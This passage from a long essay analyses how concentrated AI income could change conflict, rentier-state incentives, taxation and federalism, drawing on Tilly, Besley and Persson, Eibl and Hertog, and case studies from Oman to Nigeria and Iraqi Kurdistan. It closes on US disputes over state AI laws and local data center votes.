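Premise 3 is therefore true mainly of political power. The prize effect could drive a coup, a violent struggle over an election or an attempt to intimidate officials, because the winner could take over the state's existing claims on AI income. It could also drive smaller-scale extortion. It gives a foreign government little reason to invade to capture a chip factory, although China has other reasons to want Taiwan.

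A state may still attack AI assets that it could not use itself. Suppose two states expect a later dispute over a prize worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning it. One is building data centers that would raise its chance to 70%. Destroying them would keep the other state's chance at 50% instead of 30%. That is worth 20, so the other state gains from any attack that costs it less than 20. The state building the data centers could promise not to use its advantage, but it could not credibly commit to keeping that promise, which is the problem Powell describes.

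A government's decision to destroy an AI asset doesn't depend on whether the asset is profitable. It might bomb a data center that loses money if it trains military systems, and ignore a profitable one that serves advertisements. Kill switches and fragile supply chains reduce the incentive to capture an asset, but they don't protect it from a rival that only wants to destroy it.

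## Taxation, state capacity and governments' dependence on their citizens

If controlling a government is the surest way to capture AI income, the checks on governments matter a lot. One is their need for citizens' taxes, work and military service. AI could reduce this need by giving governments a large income from other sources and by doing the work of soldiers and officials.

### Why rulers bargained

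The sociologist Charles Tilly traced European governments' dependence on their citizens to war. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he describes rulers who needed more and more money and men to fight their neighbors. Taking these by force was slow and expensive, because peasants hid their grain or revolted and merchants moved their money elsewhere. So rulers bargained with their subjects. Assemblies approved taxes in exchange for a say in how the king spent the money, and people who paid and fought gained courts, legal rights and eventually public services. Collecting taxes also required surveyors, clerks and treasuries. These gave governments state capacity, which is the ability to tax, enforce law and deliver services.

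In a 1985 essay, Tilly compared rulers to racketeers and described representation as a by-product of their needs, not something they wanted. He saw many newer states as an exception. They got weapons and training from foreign powers, often in return for commodities or an alliance, so their armies grew strong without rulers having to bargain with their citizens. A government that paid for its army with AI income would be in a similar position.

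The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson, in *Pillars of Prosperity* (2011), explain why some governments build state capacity and others don't. A tax system costs money now and pays off later, when somebody else may be in power. Suppose a tax office costs 40 to build and will later bring in 100. Whoever governs then has to give a share *s* to the group out of power. If today's rulers have a probability *q* of still governing, their group can expect

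100 × [*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)*s*].

If institutions guarantee an equal split, the rulers expect 50 whatever the value of *q*, and they build the office. If the group out of power gets only 10% and the rulers have a 30% chance of surviving, they expect 34 and don't build it. With a 90% chance of surviving, they expect 82 and do build it, but mostly for their own benefit. If a foreign enemy makes everyone want to spend the money on defense, the rulers value the full 100 even if they lose office, so they build it. Foreign wars can therefore build states, as Tilly argued. The threat of civil war discourages investment because it makes governments less secure.

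The loser's share, *s*, also affects violence. Winning power is worth 100 × (1 − 2*s*) more than losing it, which is nothing under an equal split and 80 if the loser gets 10%. Besley and Persson show in *The Logic of Political Violence* (2011) that when this gain is small compared with wages, neither side arms. As the gain rises, the government arms first and represses an opposition that does not fight back. If it rises further, the opposition arms too, and the result is civil war. They found that shocks to wages and foreign aid affected violence as the theory predicts, but only in countries whose institutions weakly limit the government.

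AI income could multiply the 100 in this example. If it rose to 1,000, control of the government would be worth 800 where the loser gets 10%, and still nothing where the two sides share equally.

### The intelligence curse

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents rather than from taxing its citizens' work and spending. Most examples are oil exporters. The Policy Center for the New South's *Africa and the New Rentier Effect* (2019) summarizes the usual theory that officials use this unearned income to avoid building institutions and to suppress demands for democracy.

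Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the idea to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Their argument has five steps:

1. AI becomes able to do almost any job better and more cheaply than people, including jobs in armies and government offices.
2. A few companies and states control AI and the things it needs, and they collect most of the income.
3. Powerful organizations look after people either because people earn them money or because people can threaten their hold on power.
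4. Once governments live on taxes from AI companies, money spent on schools or health care no longer comes back as tax revenue.
5. Governments therefore stop investing in people, who lose their incomes and then their ability to demand anything.

Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one they attribute to oil. Oil states still need people to staff the army and the ministries, and because oil runs out, they have some reason to prepare their citizens for other work. A state funded by AI would not need that staff or have that reason to prepare its citizens. It might also fear that taxing AI companies to support its citizens would leave it behind rival states. Drago and Laine suggest tracking where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

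Step 4 is doubtful for democracies, because elected governments already spend heavily on people who bring in little revenue. The United States pays pensions and medical bills for tens of millions of retired people, who vote. But Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point out in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that these programs have unusual political protection because Americans think retirees earned the benefits by working. People who had never had a job could not claim to have earned benefits that way.

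The second half of step 5 conflicts with Restrepo's result that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If he is right, they could also pay as much tax as before. But if a government's other income had grown a hundredfold, losing that tax might barely affect its budget.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oil states have differed more than the theory suggests. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept the oil money.

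Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to the threats that rulers face. Oman's history supports this explanation, because oil alone did not help its people. Sultan Said, who ruled when companies found oil in the mid-1960s, spent 75% of his 1968 budget on defense and about 2% on health and education combined. He thought schools bred rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

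A leftist revolt began in Dhofar, in southern Oman, in 1965. By 1970 the rebels wanted to take over the whole country, and a second group was attacking towns in the north. That July the sultan's son Qaboos overthrew his father with British support and increased government spending, which more than doubled by 1971. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. Qaboos also kept funding the army, which still took 45% of a much larger budget in 1975, and the revolt was over by 1976.

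A simple calculation shows why a selfish ruler might do this. Suppose welfare programs cost 20 and reduce the chance that the ruler will lose everything in a revolution.

| Ruler | Income | Risk of losing power without welfare | Risk with welfare | Expects to keep without welfare | Expects to keep with welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, strong opposition | 30 | 30% | 5% | 21 | 9.5 |
| Oil-rich, strong opposition | 100 | 30% | 5% | 70 | 76 |
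| Oil-rich, weak opposition | 100 | 5% | 1% | 95 | 79 |
| AI-rich, weak opposition | 1,000 | 5% | 1% | 950 | 970 |

The poor ruler can't afford welfare, and the oil-rich ruler pays for it only when he is frightened. The last row counts against the intelligence curse, because a ruler with enormous wealth should be willing to pay for welfare even if it removes only a small risk.

To test their explanation beyond Oman, Eibl and Hertog studied countries where an organized mass movement threatened the regime. They compared each one with a weighted mixture of countries that had followed a similar path until then but had no such movement. In oil-rich countries whose movements sought to take over the central government, secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than the comparison predicted. Access to health care and education also became more equal. They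 found no consistent improvement in countries without oil, or in oil states facing separatists, whom rulers usually fight rather than try to buy off.

The enrollment result rests on only nine countries, and the pattern holds for leftist movements but not for religious or fascist ones. Movements also do not arise at random. Still, the evidence fits Oman's history well. It also qualifies Tilly's account, because oil states under threat delivered more services but did not become generally better at taxing or regulating. They also used more physical repression.

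This way of getting a welfare state is worrying because it may encourage conflict. Citizens can bargain by withholding money or work when the government depends on their taxes, but in a rentier state they may have to frighten the ruler, which gives them a reason to threaten violence.

Drago and Laine doubt that even this would work once governments have advanced AI. They expect surveillance to detect nearly every threat and cheap drones to defeat uprisings. If machines cut the AI-rich ruler's risk to 1% without welfare, he would expect to keep 990, compared with at most 980 if he paid for welfare. They also warn that a ruler who has bought off his people can go back to repressing them. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programs tend to last, partly because cutting them gives opponents something to rally around. That protection also depends on the opponents being a danger to the ruler.

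### Norway and the dispute over the resource curse

Norway has done far better than either country without any threat of revolution. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But before it found oil, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic largely avoided the harm.

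This is encouraging for the United States, where most of the known AI rents arise, because the country was a democracy long before it had any. But Norway is not a test of full automation, because its voters have never had to control a government that could do without them. About 70% of the government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and it still needs Norwegians to teach, police and fight.

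Some political scientists doubt that the resource curse exists. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argue that oil states may be undemocratic for reasons that predate the oil. They followed countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that relying more on oil or minerals did not make a country more authoritarian and, if anything, made it slightly more democratic.

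Andersen and Ross (2014) reply in *The Big Oil Change* that oil wealth has made dictatorships more durable only since about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit, but then governments nationalized the industry. If this is right, rents do little political damage until rulers, rather than private companies, collect them. The dispute isn't settled, but both sides' evidence suggests that an AI boom would not by itself make a government less democratic.

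### What AI does to tax revenue

Governments in rich countries raise most of their money by taxing people's wages and spending. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes two stages in which AI could erode these sources.

In the first stage, machines replace most human work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. A wage tax can never raise more than the total paid in wages. If labor's share of output falls from 60% to 10%, a 30% wage tax raises 3% of output instead of 18%. Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption. A consumption tax with a constant rate has the same effect as a wage tax combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth, so people who live on capital also pay it when they spend.

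In the second stage, AI systems produce most of the output and also use a growing share of it, for example to build more data centers and power plants. If little of this output ever reaches human consumers, a consumption tax misses most of the economy, and the government has to tax the AI systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to deciding how much of a growing forest to cut each year. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If the capital is worth 1,000 and grows by 10% a year, the government takes about 40 and leaves the rest to grow.

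These proposals would keep governments solvent, but they would not restore governments' old dependence on their citizens. Workers can strike and taxpayers can hide their earnings, but most citizens would have no similar way to withhold revenue from a tax on the capital of a few AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood work out how a government that cares about its citizens could pay for their needs, but they don't address whether a government would want to.

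The near-term outlook for the United States is much less dramatic. In the official forecast, federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. Dynan and colleagues estimate debt in four scenarios that add faster growth from AI to this forecast.

| Scenario | Extra GDP after 30 years | Who gets the extra income | Debt in 2056 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | none | – | 175 |
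| Shared gains | 16% | Everyone, in proportion | 136 |
| Unequal gains | 16% | Richest fifth | 126 |
| Unequal gains, 2% fewer workers | 16% | Richest fifth | about 126 |
| Faster growth, 6% fewer workers | 35% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 126 |

AI improves the budget in every scenario, but debt still rises well above today's level. The last scenario has about twice as much extra growth as the two with unequal gains but ends with the same debt, because all of its extra income goes to capital. The researchers assume the government taxes capital income at about 15%, compared with 25.9% for the richest fifth's income in general. At the higher rate, debt would fall to about 81% of GDP. Gordon and Patel conclude in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that how the government taxes capital matters much more for the debt than any special tax on AI.

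Most of the improvement comes from lower spending relative to GDP. In the scenario with shared gains, lower spending accounts for 30 of the 39 points and higher revenue for 2. Pensions already being paid, for example, rise with prices and not with the growing economy. Dynan and colleagues warn that Congress may not let spending fall this way, since it has usually kept revenue and many kinds of spending fairly steady as a share of GDP. If voters insist that spending keep up with growth, much of the saving will disappear. That would leave the debt higher, but it would also be a sign that the government still answers to voters.

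Other forecasts differ mainly in how many people keep working. In the Yale Budget Lab's most optimistic case, which has strong growth and no mass unemployment, debt levels off as a share of the economy, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). In disruptive scenarios from Brookings economists, described by Fortune (2026), about 6 million fewer people are working by 2036, so fewer pay income and payroll taxes and more need support. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, adds that AI could raise defense spending and increase pension costs by helping people live longer.

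### Payments from chipmakers

The US government has started to collect some AI income directly. In 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from selling certain chips to China. The charge for Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip is 25%. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that President Trump asked for 50% for the H200, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, offered 15%, and Huang accepted when Trump decided on 25%. The National Law Review describes a 25% import duty, in force since January 2026, that can apply to such chips when a company imports them into the United States and then ships them to China.

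The government has also taken shares in companies. In August 2025 it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for releasing $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won. According to court documents described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), a government lawyer told Intel not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation." A shareholder is suing over what he calls extortion, while Intel's lawyers say that the board did negotiate and won better terms. In July 2026 the Commerce Department planned to demand shares from seven more technology companies in exchange for federal funding, according to *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies* (Nitzberg, 2026). Trump said in December that he had thought about taking a stake in Nvidia too.

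The sums are still small for a government that collects more than $5 trillion a year, and the United States is nowhere near being a rentier state. Officials have approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies. If all of them sold at an assumed $25,000 each, the 25% charge would bring in about $3.6 billion, less than 0.1% of a year's revenue. A 10% stake in Nvidia would have earned about $2.8 billion of the money the company returned to shareholders last quarter. Even if the government took all of Nvidia's estimated rent of $61 billion a quarter, it would get less than 5% of its revenue that way.

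How the government gets this money is more troubling than the amount. The rulers Tilly described had to bargain with assemblies of taxpayers, who won a say in government. Here the president bargained with one executive, and Nvidia won permission to sell, which Huang called "a big gift." Democrats in Congress have objected that the administration is selling national security. If such deals supplied a large part of federal revenue, presidents would need to ask Congress for money less, and companies would have more reason to please the president.

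### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Rulers have also needed people to carry out their orders. Eibl and Hertog note that repression can fail because members of the security forces defect. Officials have quieter ways to resist, such as delaying an order, leaking it or resigning.

Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 20 people, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 64%. If machines replace all but two of those people, it falls to about 10%. One refusal seldom stops a government, and soldiers often refuse together or not at all because they watch what their comrades do. But a ruler who needs thousands of people to carry out an order cannot be sure beforehand that they will. Machines would preserve this uncertainty only if someone designed them to refuse illegal orders.

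Changes in weapons have shifted the balance of power between rulers and citizens before. In a later chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine describe how bronze, which was scarce, let a small elite in chariots dominate the battlefield. Iron was cheap enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Automated weapons could shift power back toward whoever can afford the most machines. But mass armies have not reliably spread power, since many governments that relied on them have been brutal dictatorships.

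### Peace through a stronger state

A stronger state might also be more peaceful. The small Gulf monarchies had hardly any government before oil. They used oil revenue to build police forces, armies and welfare systems, and have had no major civil war since. If AI gave governments more money and better information, they could prevent many revolts and perhaps a lot of ordinary crime.

Besley and Persson's ranking suggests that this peace might be repression, which can replace civil war when a government becomes too strong for its opponents to fight. Fewer people may die, but a state that uses violence against peaceful opponents is still in conflict with them.

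Surveillance would also harm many people who were never a threat. In a country of 10 million people with 1,000 violent plotters, an AI system that flags 99% of the plotters and 1% of everyone else would flag 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. A government that needs its citizens' work and taxes loses some of both when it locks up so many people, so it has a reason to check each case carefully, whereas a government that lives on AI income loses very little by arresting everyone flagged.

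Norway shows that a capable state can keep the peace without repression, because courts, elections and a free press limit what its police can do. Where those limits are missing, a stronger state may mainly protect the ruler from the public. It does much less to protect him from insiders, who have more to gain from seizing power when the state is rich and strong. The rebels in Dhofar never overthrew Sultan Said of Oman, but his son did.

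## Federalism and the regional division of AI wealth

Rulers may depend on regional governments as well as on individual citizens. According to *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024), regional officials in a federation owe their positions to local politics. A locally elected governor can defy the president and keep his job, while a provincial official appointed by the president usually can't.

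Concentrated AI wealth could upset a federation if the central government collects so much of it that it no longer needs the regions, or if one region becomes rich enough to do without the central government.

### How federalism can limit conflict

Federalism lowers the stakes of national office. In the earlier tax office example, winning power was worth 80 more than losing it if the losers got 10% of the 100. If regional governments control 60 of the 100, the national government has 40 to spend, and winning is worth 32 more than losing if the losers still get 10%. But if AI brings in another 200 and all of it goes to the national government, the difference rises to 192, even without any change to the constitution.

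People and companies can leave a region that treats them badly, which is usually easier than fighting its government. A governor who knows this has a reason to treat them better.

Finally, regions can resist the center together. James Madison argued in *Federalist* No. 46 that an abuse of national power would alarm all the states and lead them to act together. Suppose the center can seize 10 from one of ten regions. If only that region resists, by holding back revenue and cooperation, the center loses 3, so the seizure is worthwhile. If all ten resist, the center loses 30, and it is not. But if AI companies paid their taxes directly to the center, and regional cooperation were worth only a quarter as much as before, resistance by all ten regions would cost the center 7.5, less than the 10 it would gain.

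### When a federation is self-enforcing

A federation can fail because its center is too strong or too weak. In *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, de Figueiredo and Weingast (2005) look for arrangements that both the center and the regions have an incentive to keep. The center needs enough power to provide goods such as defense and to stop regions from free riding, but the same power can help it take over the regions' authority.

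Their model, set out in a 1997 draft, depends on the cost of leaving. Suppose a region pays the center 100 a year, and the center values next year's money at 90% of this year's. The center can return most of the 100 as services each year, or it can cheat by keeping everything for one year and losing the region. If the region can leave freely, cheating gains the center 100. Keeping 10 every year is worth the same (10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on adds up to 100), so the region can demand as much as 90 and still expect the center to honor the deal. If the region would have to give up 300 to the center when it left, cheating would be more attractive, and the center would honor the deal only if it kept at least 37 a year.

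The table assumes that a region gets two dollars' worth of services for each dollar the center returns to it, because defense is cheaper when regions share it.

| Cost of leaving | Center keeps each year | Center returns | Value to the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| 300 | 37 | 63 | 126 |
| 500 | 55 | 45 | 90 |

In the last row, the region pays 100 a year for services worth 90. It would have been better off never joining, but it stays because leaving would cost 500 and save only 10 a year. Regions get better terms when leaving would cost them less.

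These are the best terms a region can get, and only if the regions agree on when the center has gone too far. De Figueiredo and Weingast think a written constitution helps by giving every region the same standard for judging this. The numbers also depend on the assumption that the center gains whatever the region loses by leaving. If leaving means a stalemated civil war from which the center gains nothing, the center has less reason to cheat, and the region's position improves.

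AI could change these terms. An automated army that made secession hopeless would move every region down the table. A region that controlled a chokepoint might move up if it could keep the chokepoint after seceding.

### What AI wealth does to Weingast's five conditions

Federations differ a lot in how much independence their regions really have. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argued that the right kind of federalism protected markets in England and the United States by limiting the state's ability to confiscate wealth. He calls this market-preserving federalism, and it has five conditions, which he restates in *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism* (2007):

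1. There is a hierarchy of governments, each with a defined area of authority.
2. Regional governments have the main authority over their local economies and public services.
3. The national government maintains a common market, in which goods, workers and capital can move freely.
4. Every government faces a hard budget constraint, which means that nobody will bail it out if it overspends.
5. Institutions protect this division of authority, so the center cannot change it alone.

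Weingast writes about prosperity rather than peace, but people can also leave regions that meet these conditions, and those regions can resist the central government.

AI wealth is unlikely to abolish the hierarchy of local, state and national government, but it can make it harder to decide which level has authority. Zoning has always been a local matter and export controls a national one, but a model that a company trains in one state and sells in all fifty could reasonably fall under either state or federal jurisdiction.

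AI has a mixed effect on regional autonomy. Data centers need land, water and electricity, which local officials often have some control over, but regional governments also need money. Agrawal and Fox (2026), in *The Smarter State*, expect AI to shift income from labor to capital, and tax bases toward consumption. An American state that relies on sales taxes could gain revenue if it taxes digital services, while one that relies on taxing wages could lose revenue.

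In a common market, regions compete for people as well as for companies. If most of a region's taxes come from a few AI companies, its governor will still worry about those companies leaving but may hardly notice ordinary families leaving. Agrawal and Fox add that larger jurisdictions may benefit more from using AI in government because they have more data. Small states could fall behind unless they pool their data.

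The budget condition depends on how governments share the revenue. When a central government collects a tax and divides it equally among *n* regions, each region gets back only 1/*n* of any extra dollar it raises. Weingast calculates that one of Argentina's 23 provinces would get about four centavos of each extra peso. Chinese provinces kept an average of 89% of their extra revenue between 1981 and 1992, when the country was growing fast. If the U.S. federal government taxed data centers and shared the money equally among the 50 states, a state whose new data center raised $100 million in tax would get $2 million, along with the noise and the demand for power. Equal sharing would give states little reason to host data centers, even though it might seem fair.

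AI wealth threatens the fifth condition most. Carlos Salinas, Mexico's president from 1988 to 1994, removed more than half of the country's governors in a single term. Weingast writes that political scientists know too little about what stops presidents elsewhere from doing this, although many emphasize political parties. A president whose party needs local politicians to win elections has a reason to leave them their powers, but a large independent income from AI might reduce that need.

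Jonathan Rodden and Susan Rose-Ackerman, quoted in Ballotpedia's *Market preserving federalism*, argue that federations often won't behave as Weingast predicts, and that when they don't, decentralization can make an economy less efficient. Weingast himself thinks federalism as such has no single effect.

### A center that no longer needs its regions

Mexico was a federation on paper throughout the 70 years that one party, the PRI, ran the country. *The Performance and Stability of Federalism, Mexican Style* (Weingast 2003) explains that the party controlled most of the money towns and states spent, and withheld it from places that voted for the opposition.

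Suppose a town's voters value having an opposition mayor at 10 and the town's budget at 30. If the ruling party can withhold the whole budget, the voters will support it even though they dislike it. If the town raises 25 of the 30 itself, the party can withhold only 5, and the voters will choose the opposition. Mexico's ruling party, the PRI, began to lose this kind of control as trade with the United States gave some towns an income of their own. Towns that exported goods or sent workers abroad were the most likely to abandon the PRI.

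A federal government that collected most AI income could use that money as the PRI used its budget. It would not have to repeal any state's powers, because states that couldn't pay for schools and roads without federal money would be reluctant to use those powers.

Transfers from the central government can also strengthen local bosses. *A Rentier Theory of Subnational Regimes* (Gervasoni, 2010) found that Argentine provinces were more likely to be undemocratic if they received disproportionately large transfers and collected very little tax themselves. Their governors resembled the rulers of oil-rich rentier states, but their rent came from the national treasury. Provinces with large transfers per resident also tend to have small populations, so the transfers may not explain the whole difference. *Fiscal Origins of Subnational Democracy* (Díaz Rioseco and Alberti Chesta, 2022) notes that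 some provinces with large transfers have competitive politics, and finds that the money entrenches governors less when it passes on to town governments.

Neither Mexico's party machine nor Argentina's provincial bosses caused a civil war. Weingast thinks politicians formed the PRI partly to end the violence that followed the Mexican Revolution. A center that has bought off its regions can stay peaceful for a long time, although there is also more to gain by capturing it.

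A central government can take so much from the regions that they no longer benefit from belonging to the federation. De Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast, in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, suggest that this is a danger in Russia. A federation whose regions no longer benefit is stable only while the center can force them to stay.

### A region that no longer needs the center

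At independence in 1960, Nigeria had three large regions, and each was entitled to half the revenue from the minerals it produced. Most of the oil was in the east and the Niger Delta. After two coups in 1966 and massacres of Igbo people in the north, the military government announced in May 1967 that it would divide the country into 12 states. This would have separated the Igbo heartland from most of the oil. Three days later the Eastern Region declared independence as Biafra. The war lasted until January 1970 and killed perhaps a million or more people, mostly through hunger.

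The massacres gave easterners a much stronger reason to secede than oil did. But oil made independence look affordable and gave the federal government more reason to prevent it. Both sides demanded royalties from the oil companies in the weeks before the fighting started.

After Nigeria's civil war, the central government took most of the oil money. The share reserved for the producing areas fell below 2% in the 1980s, and people in the Niger Delta got little from the oil except pollution. The 1999 constitution raised the share to at least 13%, which may have helped but did not prevent an armed revolt in the delta in the 2000s. Attacks on pipelines cut oil production until the government offered the fighters an amnesty in 2009. Nigeria has therefore suffered from both dangers, since a rich region tried to leave and the central government then took that region's wealth.

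Iraqi Kurdistan shows how a regional government can overestimate its independence. Iraq's 2005 constitution recognized Kurdistan as a federal region with its own government and forces, and the region was supposed to receive 17% of the national budget after certain expenses were deducted. The Kurds signed their own contracts with foreign oil companies and began exporting oil through a pipeline to Turkey. Baghdad stopped the budget payments in 2014. That summer, Kurdish forces took the oil city of Kirkuk when the Iraqi army fled from the Islamic State.

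In September 2017, about 93% of voters in a Kurdish referendum in Iraq chose independence. Three weeks later Iraqi forces retook Kirkuk, mostly within a day, and the Kurds lost about half of their oil exports. The rest depended on a pipeline through Turkey, which Turkey shut in 2023 after losing an arbitration case that Iraq had brought. Exports resumed in September 2025 under a deal in which Iraq's state oil company sells the oil.

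Broader studies suggest that these cases reflect a general tendency. *Inequality and Conflict in Federations* (Deiwiks, Cederman and Gleditsch, 2012) examines regions in 31 federal states between 1991 and 2005. In very unequal federations, both the richer and the poorer regions were more likely to see secessionist conflict than regions near the average. *The Political Economy of Secessionism* reports the same pattern and finds that oil or gas in a region makes secessionism much more likely.

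*Natural-Resource Rents and Internal Conflicts* (Farzanegan, Lessmann and Markwardt, 2013) gives some reason to think that federalism helps limit conflict over resource wealth. In 91 countries between 1984 and 2004, higher resource rents went with a higher risk of internal conflict, but the link was weaker in decentralized countries. The paper measures conflict with a consultancy's risk ratings, which cover terrorism and unrest as well as civil war. Analysts may give a country a good rating because its institutions look sound, so the ratings are weaker evidence than a count of deaths. Countries may also find it easier to decentralize when they are already peaceful.

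An American state that became rich from AI would have more trouble seceding than Biafra did. Oil stays in the ground when a border moves, but an AI company can relocate its headquarters and many of its engineers to another state. The industry is also spread out. Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are in California, Virginia has the largest cluster of data centers, and all of them need chips from Taiwan. Morelli and Rohner found oil less dangerous when it is spread evenly than when it lies under a single group's homeland, and the American AI industry is closer to the first case. A single AI cluster could be more dangerous in a smaller federation or one with deep ethnic divisions.

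### Regional parties and ethnic conflict

Giving regions more power can satisfy people who want to govern themselves, but it can also help them secede. Brancati (2006), in *Decentralization*, finds both effects in 30 democracies between 1985 and 2000. Decentralization reduced ethnic conflict and secessionism directly by giving people more control over their own affairs. But it also increased them indirectly by encouraging regional parties, which reinforce regional identities, favor some groups over others and can mobilize people to fight. Whether a country ends up safer depends on which effect is larger.

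Brancati's later book, *Peace by Design*, looks at what makes regional parties strong. In a review of the book, Lyon (2010) lists the factors as the number and size of regional legislatures, how voters elect the upper house, and whether regional and national elections happen at the same time. When the elections coincide, for example, national parties attract voters more easily in regional races too. Lyon objects that the statistics leave out too much of what happens in each country, and that a pattern across countries is not in itself an explanation. This is fair, though Brancati also studied Czechoslovakia, Spain and India in detail. She criticizes case studies in general because researchers often pick either successes or failures, and so find whatever they expected.

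Bakke and Wibbels (2006) also doubt that one federal design suits every country. In *Diversity, Disparity, and Civil Conflict in Federal States*, they find that a design's effect depends on a society's wealth and ethnic makeup.

AI wealth could help a regional party appeal to voters by arguing that their region pays for everyone else and would be richer alone. In the United States, the same two parties compete for national and state offices, and a party that campaigned for one state against the other 49 would have little hope of winning the presidency. This party system provides considerable protection against such appeals, and AI wealth has not weakened it so far.

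### Who makes the rules for AI in the United States

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge laws that are more than "minimally burdensome," and told the Commerce Department to list laws the department objected to. He also threatened to restrict broadband funding and other grants to states with AI laws. The White House said it would spare laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

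Six months later, the administration had given no sign of suing a state over its AI law or withholding money, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report. State legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, and some of the sponsors were Republicans. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to make developers of the most advanced models hire independent auditors. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the president's threat, saying Illinois is "pretty independent."

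In June 2026, a bipartisan group in the House proposed that federal law preempt, or override, state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). By mid-June, important members of both parties had harshly criticized the draft. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

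There is a reasonable case for national rules. Trump argues that a patchwork of state laws would slow the industry in its race with China. Weingast's idea of a common market offers a related reason, since 50 sets of rules for the same product could act as internal trade barriers. Small companies, unlike large ones, may also be unable to afford lawyers for every state.

A state might also regulate too little. Illinois has just under 4% of the American population. If it passes a law that prevents an AI-assisted biological attack somewhere in the country, more than 96% of the benefit may go to people elsewhere, while the state risks losing companies. Economists usually recommend that the national government handle problems like this, including defense.

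These are good arguments for a federal law, but they are much weaker as reasons to stop the states when no federal law would replace theirs. Congress had not agreed on national AI rules by June. State laws let legislators try different approaches. Companies that must comply with one large state's rules may follow them everywhere, so that state's mistakes can also affect people in other states.

Agrawal and Fox conclude that AI mostly reinforces the old trade-offs of fiscal federalism. National rules take advantage of scale and protect the common market, while local ones can suit local needs. States have had similar arguments with Washington over taxing online shopping. Their conclusion is a useful warning against treating every dispute about AI as new, but it may be less reliable if AI changes the economy as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

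### Data center votes and AI revenue

Local governments have a more direct power, which is to stop companies from building. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost nearly all of them. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), it won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

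Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats the dispute over data centers as a test of democratic accountability. Votes on these projects show that residents can still refuse one of the world's richest industries without using force. But the votes don't give residents a share of the profits, and the companies may build in places that are more desperate for revenue.

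Data centers supplied about 31% of the local revenue of Loudoun County, Virginia, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's auditors. Unlike an Argentine province waiting for a transfer, the county collects this money itself, but it depends on a few companies. Much of the revenue comes from a tax on computer equipment, which loses taxable value as it ages, so the county needs companies to keep buying new machines. Even so, its supervisors voted in 2025 to end automatic approval for new data centers in the areas that had allowed it.

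California's dependence is less direct, because the state taxes its residents' wages, stock pay and capital gains, all of which rise when technology shares do. In *The 2026-27 Budget: California's Fiscal Outlook* (2025), the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's nonpartisan budget adviser, attributed the recent surge in income tax revenue to enthusiasm about AI. It warned that the stock market might be overheated, and expected a budget gap of almost $18 billion despite the surge. After the dot-com crash, California's income tax revenue fell by about a quarter in one year.

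The places that earn the most from AI are also exposed to a slump in the industry. A governor with a sudden budget gap is more likely to ask Washington for help than to break with it. That makes it even less plausible that a rich American region would leave the union, but it could give the federal government more control over regions that had relied on AI revenue.

### Signs of movement toward violence

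These American disputes are all political, and none is a conflict in the sense used here. A working federation will have many disputes like them.

American states have come closer to violent conflict with the federal government before. In 1832, South Carolina declared federal tariffs void within its borders and began to raise troops. The next year, Congress authorized President Jackson to use force but also cut the tariffs, and the state backed down. In 1957, the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, and President Eisenhower sent in the army.

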